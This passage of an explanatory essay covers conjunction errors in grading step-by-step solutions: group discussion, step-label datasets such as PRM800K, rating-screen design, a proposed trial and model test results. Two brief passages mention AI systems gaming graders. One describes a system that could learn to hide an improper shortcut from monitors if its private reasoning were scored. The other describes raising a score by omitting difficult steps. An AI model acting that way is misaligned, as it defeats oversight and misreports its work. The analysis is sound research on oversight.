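The students in Santa Barbara did better in groups, especially in threes, possibly because only one member has to see the answer and explain it. Charness and colleagues compared their groups with the "truth-wins" norm, under which a group is right whenever at least one member would be right alone. If each person has a probability q of being wrong alone, a group of n people should be wrong with probability qⁿ. For unpaid students, q was 0.58, so the norm predicts an error rate of 34% in pairs and 20% in threes. The actual rates were 48% and 26%.

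The answers within each group give a better idea of the effect of discussion. The next table compares them with the numbers expected if students in groups had answered like those who worked alone.

| | All right: expected | All right: actual | Mixed: expected | Mixed: actual | All wrong: expected | All wrong: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pairs, $2 | 4.9 | 12 | 13.6 | 5 | 9.5 | 11 |
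| 13 threes, $2 | 1.0 | 9 | 9.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 19 pairs, $4 | 8.5 | 16 | 8.4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 16 threes, $4 | 4.8 | 14 | 10.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Of the 76 groups, 51 were entirely right, compared with about 19 expected without discussion. Another 16 were entirely wrong, close to the 15 or so expected. Discussion seems to have spread the right answer far more often than the wrong one, and to have helped little in groups where nobody saw the right answer. This is only an inference, because the students did not write down their answers before they talked.

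The evidence that pairs do better than individuals is also weaker than it looks. Charness and colleagues found a significant difference, but their test treated the answers of the 94 students in pairs as independent, even though partners had influenced each other. The improvement in groups of three is much larger.

Still, the one person who is right can fail to persuade the group. In three of the groups of three, only one student answered correctly. No group had two right answers and one wrong. Charness and colleagues suggest that once one person has persuaded another, the third may give in to the majority without being convinced. Two graders who share a mistake could sway a third in the same way.

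The most confident person in a discussion may persuade the others despite being wrong. This danger is probably greater in rating than in the Linda problem, where the right answer is easy to defend once someone has thought of it. A division by zero is also easy to demonstrate, because a grader can point to the line, but it can be much harder to show whether an unfamiliar lemma holds. Heath and Gonzalez (1995) found that talking to others made people more confident in their decisions but did not improve the decisions.

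### Discussing ratings after giving them

Each grader should record her numbers before she sees anyone else's, to limit the spread of mistakes. The group then discusses the solution, and each member records new numbers without having to agree. The team keeps both sets, so it can see who changed her mind and, for solutions that experts have checked, whether the change was an improvement.

The team should not average the later ratings as if they were independent. If ratings by n graders have an average correlation of r with each other, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

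n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ratings. With three graders and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2, so the second and third ratings add almost nothing to the precision of the score. A mistake that all three now share will not average out at all.

Having three people grade every solution triples the cost even before any discussion, so most projects can afford discussion for only some solutions. Graders should discuss the solutions they disagree on, but disagreement won't reveal mistakes they all make. At the error rate of unpaid students working alone, two people would both be wrong about a third of the time. Graders should therefore also discuss any solution for which one of them gave numbers that break the conjunction rule, which software can detect, and a few chosen at random from those on which everyone agreed.

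## Grading each reasoning step in a rating interface

Developers of AI systems already employ people to judge reasoning one step at a time, mostly to produce training data for other models. Although nobody designed the rating interfaces to prevent conjunction errors, choices such as where to divide a solution and whether to stop at the first mistake determine which claims a grader judges and whether her answers can contradict each other.

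### Two early collections of step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to check a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each line of a solution counted as one step. Graders saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if they found one. A step had a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Software then labelled every step before the marked one "correct", and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, about six per solution.

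Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a much larger collection called PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems. They trained a version of GPT-4 to start each step on a new line, and gave labellers three verdicts:

- "Neutral" meant that the step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, but did not advance the solution.
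- "Positive" meant that the step had all these qualities and also made progress.
- "Negative" covered every other step.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the model wrote whole solutions and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current grading model had rated highly but that had wrong answers, so only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer.

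Both teams found that they had to select their graders carefully. Uesato and colleagues required candidates to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 passed. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They kept adding checked questions during the project and removed graders whose work became too poor.

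Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Graders in both projects could therefore see whether the final answer was right, so they were unlikely to judge "right answer with a sound argument" more probable than "right answer". A team can use this safeguard only if it already knows the answer.

### From verdicts on steps to a score for the whole

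Developers use step labels to train a process reward model, which learns to predict the verdict after each step. An outcome reward model instead learns from whether the final answer is right. They use either kind to pick the best of many solutions or to reward an AI system during training.

Uesato and colleagues labelled a step correct only if it and all earlier steps were correct, so the label on step 4 covers steps 1 to 4. Each label therefore applies to a conjunction that grows with every step. After the first mistake, every later step is also labelled incorrect, so the labels cannot contain a conjunction error.

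Each label in PRM800K applies to only one step. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, so they judged each step only after accepting all the earlier ones. The trained model's step probabilities are therefore close to the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. They also tried using the lowest step score, but the product with "neutral" counted as positive worked best.

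When the process reward model chose among many solutions, it picked one with the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 220 questions from recent examinations, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. These figures support using step labels as training data, but they do not show how often the chosen solutions also had sound arguments, because they count only right answers.

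Uesato and colleagues checked whether solutions with right answers also had sound reasoning. For each of ten models, two people graded 200 such solutions. One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, answered 76.5% of the problems correctly. On average, graders found a wrong step in 19.8% of its right answers, so about 61 of every 100 problems had both a right answer and a sound argument. However, both graders found a mistake in only 7.9% of the right answers, while at least one did in 31.7%. The number of right and sound solutions per 100 problems is therefore about 52 if one grader's objection is enough to reject a solution, and about 70 if both must object.

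Graders had agreed much better on the training solutions, where they named the same first wrong step 92% of the time. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole argument was correct. But two people who call most solutions sound will often agree by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

Mistakes are harder to judge when the answer is right. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly multiplied six by two. Some graders will call this a wrong step, and others will call it careless wording. A team comparing "right answer" with "right answer and no wrong step" needs to decide in advance how to treat such cases.

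### Who grades the steps in 2025 and 2026

Developers now get many of their step labels from software. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls reliance on human labels or known answers the main bottleneck, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as a benchmark and a starting point for cheaper methods.

One common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step itself is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) warns that the scores can be too high when a model reflects on its work, presumably because it repairs its own mistakes, so a wrong step can pass as a right one. In *ScalePRM*, a model instead checks each step several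 times and software combines the verdicts. Automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

People often check only a sample of the automatic labels:

- In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers reviewed 450 labels on reasoning about software tests and corrected 46 of them, or 10%. They could see the labels they were reviewing, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves.
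- In *PRO-Step* (2026), researchers labelled 50 sequences of searches, reasoning and answers, and agreed with the AI labeller on 84% of the steps.
- In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), people and an AI grader agreed on 85.9% of 600 proofs. When all eight of the AI grader's votes were for "no error", people found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs. When one vote differed, they found one in 30.2%. A team could use such disagreement to decide which proofs most need a human grader.

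Experts still grade difficult proofs from scratch. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of solutions to open-ended problems, experts judged every step and went through three rounds of review, which took over 500 hours. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators judge the whole proof but record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error.

Other projects rate each solution as a whole. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. In *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians judged each solution to a research problem. In one set of problems, a problem counted as solved only if all its graders called the solution correct.

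These designs differ in what they ask and in how much help they give:

| Project | What the grader records | Where grading stops | Help on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | The first major mistake | At that mistake | Reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues, second phase | One of three verdicts on each step | At the first negative step | Correct final answer |
| *Hard2Verify* | A verdict on each step | At the last step | Official solution |
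| *AdvancedMathBench* | A verdict on the proof and a list of issues | At the first fatal error | AI assessments and sometimes an official solution |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* | A score from 0 to 7 and a written reason | At the end of the proof | Marking scheme and reference solution |

The AI assessments in *AdvancedMathBench* include a prediction of the first wrong step. The instructions tell annotators not to trust it by default, but it could still influence them. It would be safer to show the prediction only after annotators have recorded their own verdicts.

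### How well people judge small units of text

The best evidence on how people judge small units comes from checking facts in AI-written text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with separate verdicts on their clauses. Freelancers checked 120 human- or AI-written summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles for unsupported statements. Three people gave each summary an overall rating. Three people also judged each clause as supported or unsupported, and software averaged their verdicts.

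On a 100-point scale, different people's scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when they rated the whole summary and 7.8 when they rated its clauses. Raters therefore agreed more when they judged clauses, though the size of the gain is uncertain. It was largest for stories, where the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8, but the whole-summary ratings for stories came from an earlier study with other raters. Some of the gain may also come from averaging many verdicts, which cancels out some random mistakes. Both methods ranked the AI systems in the same order.

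In another experiment, the researchers put errors into 50 summaries and left 50 unchanged. People judged 93% of the clauses correctly and took a median of 41 seconds for each. Highlighting the relevant passages in the source text saved time on the first five clauses, before people knew the text well, but did not improve accuracy or agreement. In a proof, highlighting the earlier steps that each step relies on might likewise save time without preventing mistakes.

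In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used even smaller units. They had an AI model divide AI-written biographies of 183 people into single-fact statements, which people then corrected. Other people checked each fact against Wikipedia. When two people checked the same facts, they agreed 88–96% of the time, depending on which system had written the biography. Each biography contained about 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to check.

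In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, some facts had support and others did not, so a grader with one box per sentence would often have had to judge a conjunction. The same problem can arise when each line of a solution counts as one step. "The triangle is isosceles, so its base angles are 40 degrees" makes at least two claims, and a grader may approve both because one is obviously right.

The final score in *FActScore* is the share of facts that have support, so one invented fact among 35 barely lowers it. That may be reasonable for a biography, where readers can ignore one bad fact, but not for a proof that depends on every step.

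### An experiment on checking AI reasoning

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the layout of a solution helps people find its mistakes. They randomly assigned university students to one of four formats and analysed the results of 125 of them. Each student checked ten solutions to school problems, each with four to seven steps. Nine of the solutions contained an error the researchers had chosen, such as a missing step, a contradiction or a wrong calculation.

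| Format | Correct verdict on the solution | Correct wrong step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simple program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram with arrows between steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, which is better than the average for any format. The verdicts alone therefore can't show whether a format made students better at finding mistakes or just more suspicious. The wrong step is harder to guess, and the diagram's advantage over plain text was larger when students had to name it, at 19 points. None of the three interactive formats was significantly faster than plain text.

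Zhou and colleagues give the same test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time. Three such different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results, so some of these figures are probably misprints. The interactive formats also shared several features, including a summary of the problem and a colour for each quantity, so the experiment cannot show which feature helped. The students were also checking mathematics far below their level.

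None of these studies of summaries, biographies and school problems measured conjunction errors, because their graders never estimated both the probability that a whole text was right and the probability that one of its parts was. The results suggest that smaller units and clearer layouts improve agreement and help graders find mistakes, but they don't yet show that these changes make people's probability estimates follow the conjunction rule.

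### What separate boxes can miss

A grader can judge every written step correctly and still approve a bad solution, because a necessary step may be missing. Suppose the task is to find the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is at least 4. The solution shows that x + 9/x is never below 6 and concludes that 6 is the smallest value. But the expression equals 6 only when x is 3, which the problem rules out. The right answer is 6.25. The solution needed to check whether x could be 3, but a form with one box per written step has no box for a missing step.

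The remedy is to ask whether each step follows from the earlier ones or whether something is missing. *AdvancedMathBench* tells annotators to accept a claim only if the proof sufficiently justifies it, and to note plausible claims that lack support. Without such a rule, an AI system could improve its score by leaving out the difficult part. Min and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their score, which can rise when a system writes fewer facts.

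Steps can also look right separately but contradict each other. A solution may use a speed of 60 kilometres an hour in step 2 and 50 in step 5, with correct arithmetic in both. *VersaPRM* (2025) requires a good step to fit logically with the steps before it. To make this easier to check, the screen can list the values and assumptions so far next to the current step. The interactive formats of Zhou and colleagues included a similar summary, but only of the information in the problem.

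Some mistakes lie in the overall approach. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers sometimes followed long series of reasonable steps that made slow progress. The criteria in *VersaPRM* allow a step to be rated good when it leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. A solution could also use a method that the problem forbids, or correctly answer a different question. The form should therefore ask whether the method could answer the problem as set before it asks about individual steps, because a grader who has approved ten steps may be reluctant to say that the whole approach was wrong.

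Dividing the text can hide how its parts depend on each other. In *FActScore*, some facts seemed irrelevant only because they depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. Automatic division can also create steps that make no sense. One grader for Uesato and colleagues marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

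To prevent this, a person should check how the reasoning is divided and be able to split or join steps. Each step should also name the earlier steps it uses. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly gives an AI grader each step with its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion. In an interface for human graders, software could then flag every later step that relies on a step marked wrong.

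Step-level grading also takes a lot of concentration. Zhou and colleagues gave each student only ten solutions because earlier research had linked long checking tasks to falling accuracy, but they did not measure fatigue. At the clause experiment's pace of 41 seconds per step, a 20-step solution would take about 14 minutes to grade.

Graders can save time by judging only some of the units. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses produced much the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, although raters disagreed more. This works poorly for proofs, because a grader who checks five of ten steps at random will miss a single wrong step half the time. It is better for graders to stop at the first definite mistake, give numbers only for doubtful steps, and work in short sessions. Including already checked solutions throughout each session would show when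 graders' accuracy begins to fall.

### Written solutions and private reasoning

The step verdicts described here apply to a written solution, the text that an AI system presents as its answer. Many systems first produce a private chain of thought, where they may try several ideas and abandon some. If the system makes a mistake there and later corrects it, the written solution can still be right. Even when the written solution is sound, the system may have found its answer another way. Uesato and colleagues warn that even written reasoning may not match the calculation inside the neural network.

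In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the private chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system learns to earn higher scores. The main argument for such a rule is that scoring private reasoning would teach the system to make that reasoning look good. A system that takes an improper shortcut might keep taking it but stop mentioning it, and people looking for misconduct would lose useful evidence.

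Grading a written solution also teaches a system to please its graders, but graders can check whether a proof is valid without knowing how the system found it. The rating screen should therefore show only the written solution if human verdicts will be used for training. Researchers can still study the private reasoning, as long as their verdicts do not affect the system's rewards.

### One screen for a six-step solution

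The following screen is for a grader who does not know the right answer. The left side shows the problem and a growing list of values and assumptions. The right side shows one step at a time and lists by number the earlier steps it uses. The grader can go back at any point.

1. **The approach.** The first question is "If every step were carried out correctly, would this method answer the problem as set?" The grader chooses "yes", "no" or "unsure". "No" ends the grading.
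2. **The steps.** For each step, she chooses "right", "wrong", "something is missing" or "unsure". "Wrong" ends the grading, and she explains the mistake in one sentence.
3. **The doubtful steps.** Suppose she is unsure of steps 3 and 5. The screen says, "Imagine 100 solutions that you have checked as carefully as this one and that leave you with the same doubts." It asks in how many of them step 3 is right, in how many step 5 is right, and in how many both are right. She enters 80, 90 and 75.
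4. **The whole solution.** The screen asks in how many of the same 100 the final answer is right. Directly below, it asks in how many the final answer is right, every step is right and nothing is missing. She enters 85 and 70.

The screen shows each pair of answers as one frame of dots inside another, as in the display for two steps. The 75 solutions in which both doubtful steps are right fit inside the 80 in which step 3 is right, and the 70 sound solutions fit inside the 85 with right answers. If an inner frame is too big to fit, the grader can change either number, and the screen keeps her original answers.

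Software can also make two checks that a pair of frames does not show. If a rater says that step 3 is right in 80 out of 100 solutions and step 5 in 90, both must be right in at least 70. If the rater then says that both are right in 75, the last answer, for the whole solution, cannot be higher than 75, because a sound solution needs both steps.

The components come before the combination because that order reduced errors in the experiment about Ralph, the building inspector. The wording about 100 solutions with the same doubts is new and untested. Unlike a question about the system's solutions in general, it lets the count reflect what the grader found in this solution. But it also keeps her attention on one solution, which may weaken the benefit of asking for counts, as naming Linda seemed to do.

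At 41 seconds per step, the verdicts alone would take about four minutes, and difficult proofs would take much longer. A team can save time by asking for counts on only some solutions until a trial shows that the counts help.

The table lists the four methods on this screen and the evidence for each. None of the studies described so far has shown that any of these methods reduces conjunction errors among people who rate AI output.

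| Method | What it looks like here | Cost | Where its support comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in place of probabilities | The grader says how many of 100 solutions are right | A few numbers per solution, and graders have to learn what the 100 solutions stand for | Only short psychology problems |
| Visible nesting of sets | A smaller frame of dots has to fit inside a larger one | Programming the display once, and time for graders to correct answers that do not fit | Only short psychology problems, which used wording more often than pictures |
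| Side-by-side comparison | "Right answer" appears directly above "right answer, every step right and nothing missing" | One extra question per solution | Only short psychology problems, with mixed results, since studies of pairwise rating compare rival answers |
| Separate judgement of each component | Each step gets a verdict, and each doubtful step gets a count | The highest of the four, at perhaps 41 seconds per step | Short psychology problems for fewer conjunction errors, and raters of AI-written summaries for better agreement |

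## Testing whether a rating interface reduces conjunction errors

A team could test whether the six-step screen reduces conjunction errors by giving it to half the raters in a group and an ordinary form to the other half. Detecting a large effect would take about 200 raters, an hour of work from each, and a set of solutions with known mistakes.

### Solutions with known mistakes

Experts first write three versions of a solution to each of 18 short problems. One problem could ask how often two dice both show a six when at least one of them does. Of the 36 possible rolls, 11 include a six and one of those is a double six, so the answer is 1/11.

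- The sound version gives this argument.
- A second version adds the six rolls with a six on the first die to the six with a six on the second. It gets 12, because it counts the double six twice, and gives the answer 1/12.
- A third version also counts 12 but then subtracts one because "a double six cannot be compared with itself". The reason is invalid, but it leads to 1/11.

Each rater sees only one version of the claim. The plain version is "The final answer is right." The detailed version is "The final answer is right, and step 2 correctly counts the rolls that include a six." A rater who expected 1/6 may doubt the answer but find the counting convincing. This combination of a doubtful statement and a convincing one produced the most errors in the psychology experiments.

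The added detail must be uncertain. If it were certain, the two claims would be equally probable, and accidentally rating the more detailed claim one point higher would count as a conjunction error. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) uses pairs of claims that always differ in probability.

### Judging the claims apart and together

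A computer randomly assigns each rater to one interface. With the old interface, raters estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a claim about a solution is true. With the new one, they consider 100 solutions that leave the same doubts and estimate how many of them the claim is true for. The new interface also draws the frames of dots when both claims are on the screen. No rater uses both interfaces, because what she learned from one could affect her answers on the other.

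| Part of the trial | What each rater judges | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First session | One claim about each of 12 solutions | The gap between raters who judged the plain claim and raters who judged the detailed one |
| Second session, a week later | The other claim about eight of these solutions, and the same claim again about four | Violations across occasions, and random error |
| End of the second session | Both claims about each of six new solutions | Violations when the claims are side by side |

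Joint evaluation comes last because it can teach raters the conjunction rule, or just teach them to make the second number lower. A trial with only joint screens could therefore show a large improvement that disappears when raters see one claim at a time.

Separate evaluation also prevents people from reading the shorter statement as a denial of the added detail. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that forecasters who saw only "suspension of relations" could not have taken it to mean "suspension but no invasion". Likewise, a rater who sees only "the final answer is right" in the first session has no reason to read it as "right, but with a mistake in step 2".

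### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of violations | The percentage of pairs in which the detailed claim gets the higher number |
| Size of the gap | The number for the detailed claim minus the number for the plain one, averaged over all pairs |
| Detection of planted errors | The percentage of flawed solutions in which the rater marks the planted step as wrong |
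| False alarms | The percentage of sound steps that the rater marks as wrong |
| Time per item | The median number of seconds per solution |

For the first two measures, the team uses the numbers that raters entered before any corrections. The average gap should include negative values. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) instead counted only the amount by which a conjunction exceeded its components. That shows how serious the violations are, but random error inflates it. If a rater's gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the excess still averages about 4 points.

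The team needs to measure both detections and false alarms, because an interface that makes raters suspicious will raise both. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found this pattern in AI judges that used a record to check whether documents were up to date. When the record was described as less authoritative, or the judges were warned that it was incomplete, two of them regained most or all of the detections they had lost, but their false alarms on matched control items also returned.

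### A rater who always answers 50%

A rater who answers 50% to every question never breaks the conjunction rule, but her answers don't distinguish sound solutions from wrong ones. Suppose half of the solutions are sound and the other half have wrong answers. A second rater gives sound solutions 90% for the plain claim and 92% for the detailed one, and gives the others 10% and 12%, so she breaks the rule every time. The average squared error, (p − x)², where p is the rater's probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, is 0.25 for the first rater and about 0.01 for the second.

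The first rater's average answers are the same for sound and flawed solutions, so the team can catch her by comparing the two averages. Imannezhad and colleagues made a similar check on GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, after asking it about the 2020 US presidential election. Its average probability for Trump minus its average for Biden ranged from −39 points in Michigan to +84 in Montana, so its consistency did not come from giving every outcome the same probability.

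Inconsistent answers can still help to locate mistakes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven leading language models were consistent with each other, and found that persistent inconsistency on an item was a sign that the probabilities were inaccurate. A project could therefore send solutions with inconsistent ratings to an expert, whichever interface it uses.

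### How many raters the trial needs

The main test could be the first joint pair, on which each rater either breaks the rule or does not. Suppose the team expects 60% of raters to break it with the old form and wants to detect a fall to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, each interface needs

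n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

raters. With rates of 0.60 and 0.40, this is (1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693)² / 0.04, or about 97, so the trial needs 194 raters in total. If one in ten will miss the second session, the team should recruit 216. Detecting a fall from 60% to only 50% would take about 388 raters per interface.

The formula assumes independent raters, so they have to work alone. Many answers from a few raters can't replace answers from many raters. Suppose ten raters per interface each judge ten pairs, and the correlation between any two results from the same rater is 0.5. By the formula for raters who share their mistakes, each rater's ten results count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent results, so the 100 results for each interface count as only about 18. At that correlation, ten raters could never provide the equivalent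 of more than 20 independent results, however many pairs they judged. A high correlation is plausible, since some of the Basel students who judged marbles almost never made the error and others almost always did.

*Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, says that testing one animal 20 times with each of two recordings gives a sample size of 1. It warns that a study with only two recordings supports conclusions about those two recordings, not about the types of call they represent. A rating trial likewise needs many different solutions as well as many raters.

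Collecting more answers from each person reduces the random error in that person's average. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which researchers could use fewer participants and more trials per person with almost no loss of statistical power, but the simulations assumed that the effect has the same direction in everyone. A team testing a rating interface cannot assume this, because the interface may confuse some raters.

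The team can analyse all the pairs together with a mixed-effects model, which treats both the raters and the solutions as samples from larger groups. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes an online calculator for planning such studies. The team can also simulate the trial in advance. For an experiment on how people choose between risks, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* estimated that a comparison with 480 participants would have 84% power to detect a small effect, while one with 120 would have only 20%.

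### Random error that looks like a conjunction error

A rater can break the conjunction rule by accident. Suppose she believes that the plain claim is 70% probable and the detailed one 65%, but each of her answers varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and she rates the detailed claim higher 36% of the time. If a new interface halved the random error, she would break the rule only 24% of the time, although her beliefs had not changed.

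If a rater believes the detailed claim is five points more probable, halving her random error would raise her violation rate from 64% to 76%. The share of violations can therefore rise or fall without any change in understanding, which is another reason to report the average gap.

On four solutions, each rater judges the same claim twice. The team can use these repeated judgements to estimate how far the noise model in Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains raters' errors. The standard deviation of the differences between a rater's first and second answers, divided by √2, is the standard deviation of the noise in a single answer.

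The repeats also limit how often random error can produce violations, if that error is equally large for both claims and as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. If raters change their answer to an identical claim 80% of the time, about half of those changes, or 40% of all repeats, should be increases, and random error of this kind cannot produce violations more often than that. The limit is never above 50%, so a violation rate of 60% would need another explanation. One possibility is that random error is greater for conjunctions, as in the later version of the noise model.

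This limit applies to answers given a week apart. When a rater judges both claims within a minute, the same mood or misreading affects both numbers, so random error should produce fewer violations. Raters may also remember some of their earlier answers, which would make random error look smaller than it is.

### Finding out which change worked

Like the frequency version of the Linda problem, the new screen changes several things at once. Extra versions of the form could show which of them had helped:

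| What may differ | What happened in the short problems | How it would show in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Response mode | People who gave numbers made fewer errors than people who ranked the claims | If the project's usual form has a seven-point scale, replacing the scale with a box for a number removes most of the errors |
| Reference class | A stated group of 100 roughly halved errors in numerical estimates | Asking for the probability that one of the 100 solutions, chosen at random, is right works as well as asking for a count |
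| Filler items | Errors disappeared and returned as Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman changed the fillers, along with other details | Errors return when questions about clarity and tone separate the two claims |
| Wording | Some people read "and" as adding two groups together | Errors fall when "both" replaces "and", with everything else the same |

A seven-point scale can also hide small errors. A rater who would have written 70 for a claim and 74 for a conjunction that includes it may choose the same point for both, and equal ratings do not violate the conjunction rule.

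The team can test all four parts by combining them in every possible way. Each part has two forms, so there are 16 versions, each used by about 12 of the 194 raters. For each part, the team still compares 97 raters who had one form with 97 who had the other. This is efficient if the parts work independently, but they may not, since Neace and colleagues found that a reference class helped people who gave numbers but not people who ranked the claims. The trial would need about four times as many raters to detect one part changing another's effect by an amount as large as that effect.

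Half of the raters on each interface should see the detailed claim first, so that an effect of question order is not mistaken for an effect of the interface on accuracy or speed. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people each estimated the probabilities of two events and of their conjunction. Their three estimates were inconsistent in 62% of trials when the conjunction came first and in 51% when it came last, though these figures include inconsistencies other than conjunction errors. People also took longer to estimate the conjunction when it came first (12.8 seconds) than when it came last (7.6 seconds).

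### Conjunction errors in language models

Language models used as raters can also break the conjunction rule, though some recent ones seldom do on standard tests. Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with 553 people who had judged, before the 2020 election, how likely Biden or Trump was to win various states and pairs of states. They ran GPT-5 once for each person, giving it that person's age, sex, education and home state and asking for first impressions. GPT-5 made the error in 18.8% of its judgements of conjunctions, compared with 58.5% for the people. The people often rated a conjunction above both of its components, which GPT-5 almost never did.

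*OptimismBench* (2026) found even lower conjunction error rates on 50 items: 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 5% for Haiku 4.5, and 10% for Mistral Large. But in 28–33% of cases, the same models broke another rule, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as its cause gets stronger. Obeying the conjunction rule is therefore weak evidence that a model handles probabilities well in general.

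Good results on a famous problem may not carry over to a reworded one. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, but it gave the wrong answer to an adapted version all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

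They then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev is built for fast decisions, so these rates may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

Other models show similar weaknesses. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised well-known probability puzzles without changing their structure, and many models did worse on the disguised versions. Models that answered without first writing out their reasoning did worst. Some models also gave the famous answer to a puzzle that the researchers had altered to make the opposite answer correct.

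The newest evidence on separate and joint evaluation comes from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang wrote 20 new descriptions of people, each with a fitting and an unlikely claim. Four model configurations (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of effort) judged the claims either in separate calls or together in one. Relative to the estimate for the unlikely claim, the estimate for the conjunction of the two claims was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate calls, less than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest.

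Jhang measured the average gap, so the result does not show that separate calls produced more violations. Even in separate calls, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort rated the conjunction below the unlikely claim on average.

These problems were about elections and people, and none asked a model to grade a worked solution. In grading, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may be a bigger danger than a conjunction error. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding an ordinary plausible explanation to wrong answers lowered the rate at which 14 AI judges rejected them by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

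### Running the same trial on a model

An AI grader can judge the same 54 solutions and the same two claims, using one prompt with the old form's wording and another with the new form's. For separate evaluation, each claim goes into a fresh call. For joint evaluation, both claims go into one call, which is repeated with their order reversed. A text-only model cannot process the frames of dots, so this version tests only the wording.

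The largest change is that the sample size is now the number of different solutions, so the trial needs many of them. A fresh call has no memory of earlier ones, so one model can judge every solution with both prompts without learning from either. But repeated calls about the same solution only show how much the model varies on that solution. From 500 answers to a single problem, a team could have concluded that Jev always obeys the conjunction rule or that it always breaks it, depending on the problem. If each prompt got its own set of solutions, detecting a fall from 60% to 40% would take about 97 per prompt. Using the same solutions for both prompts will usually require fewer.

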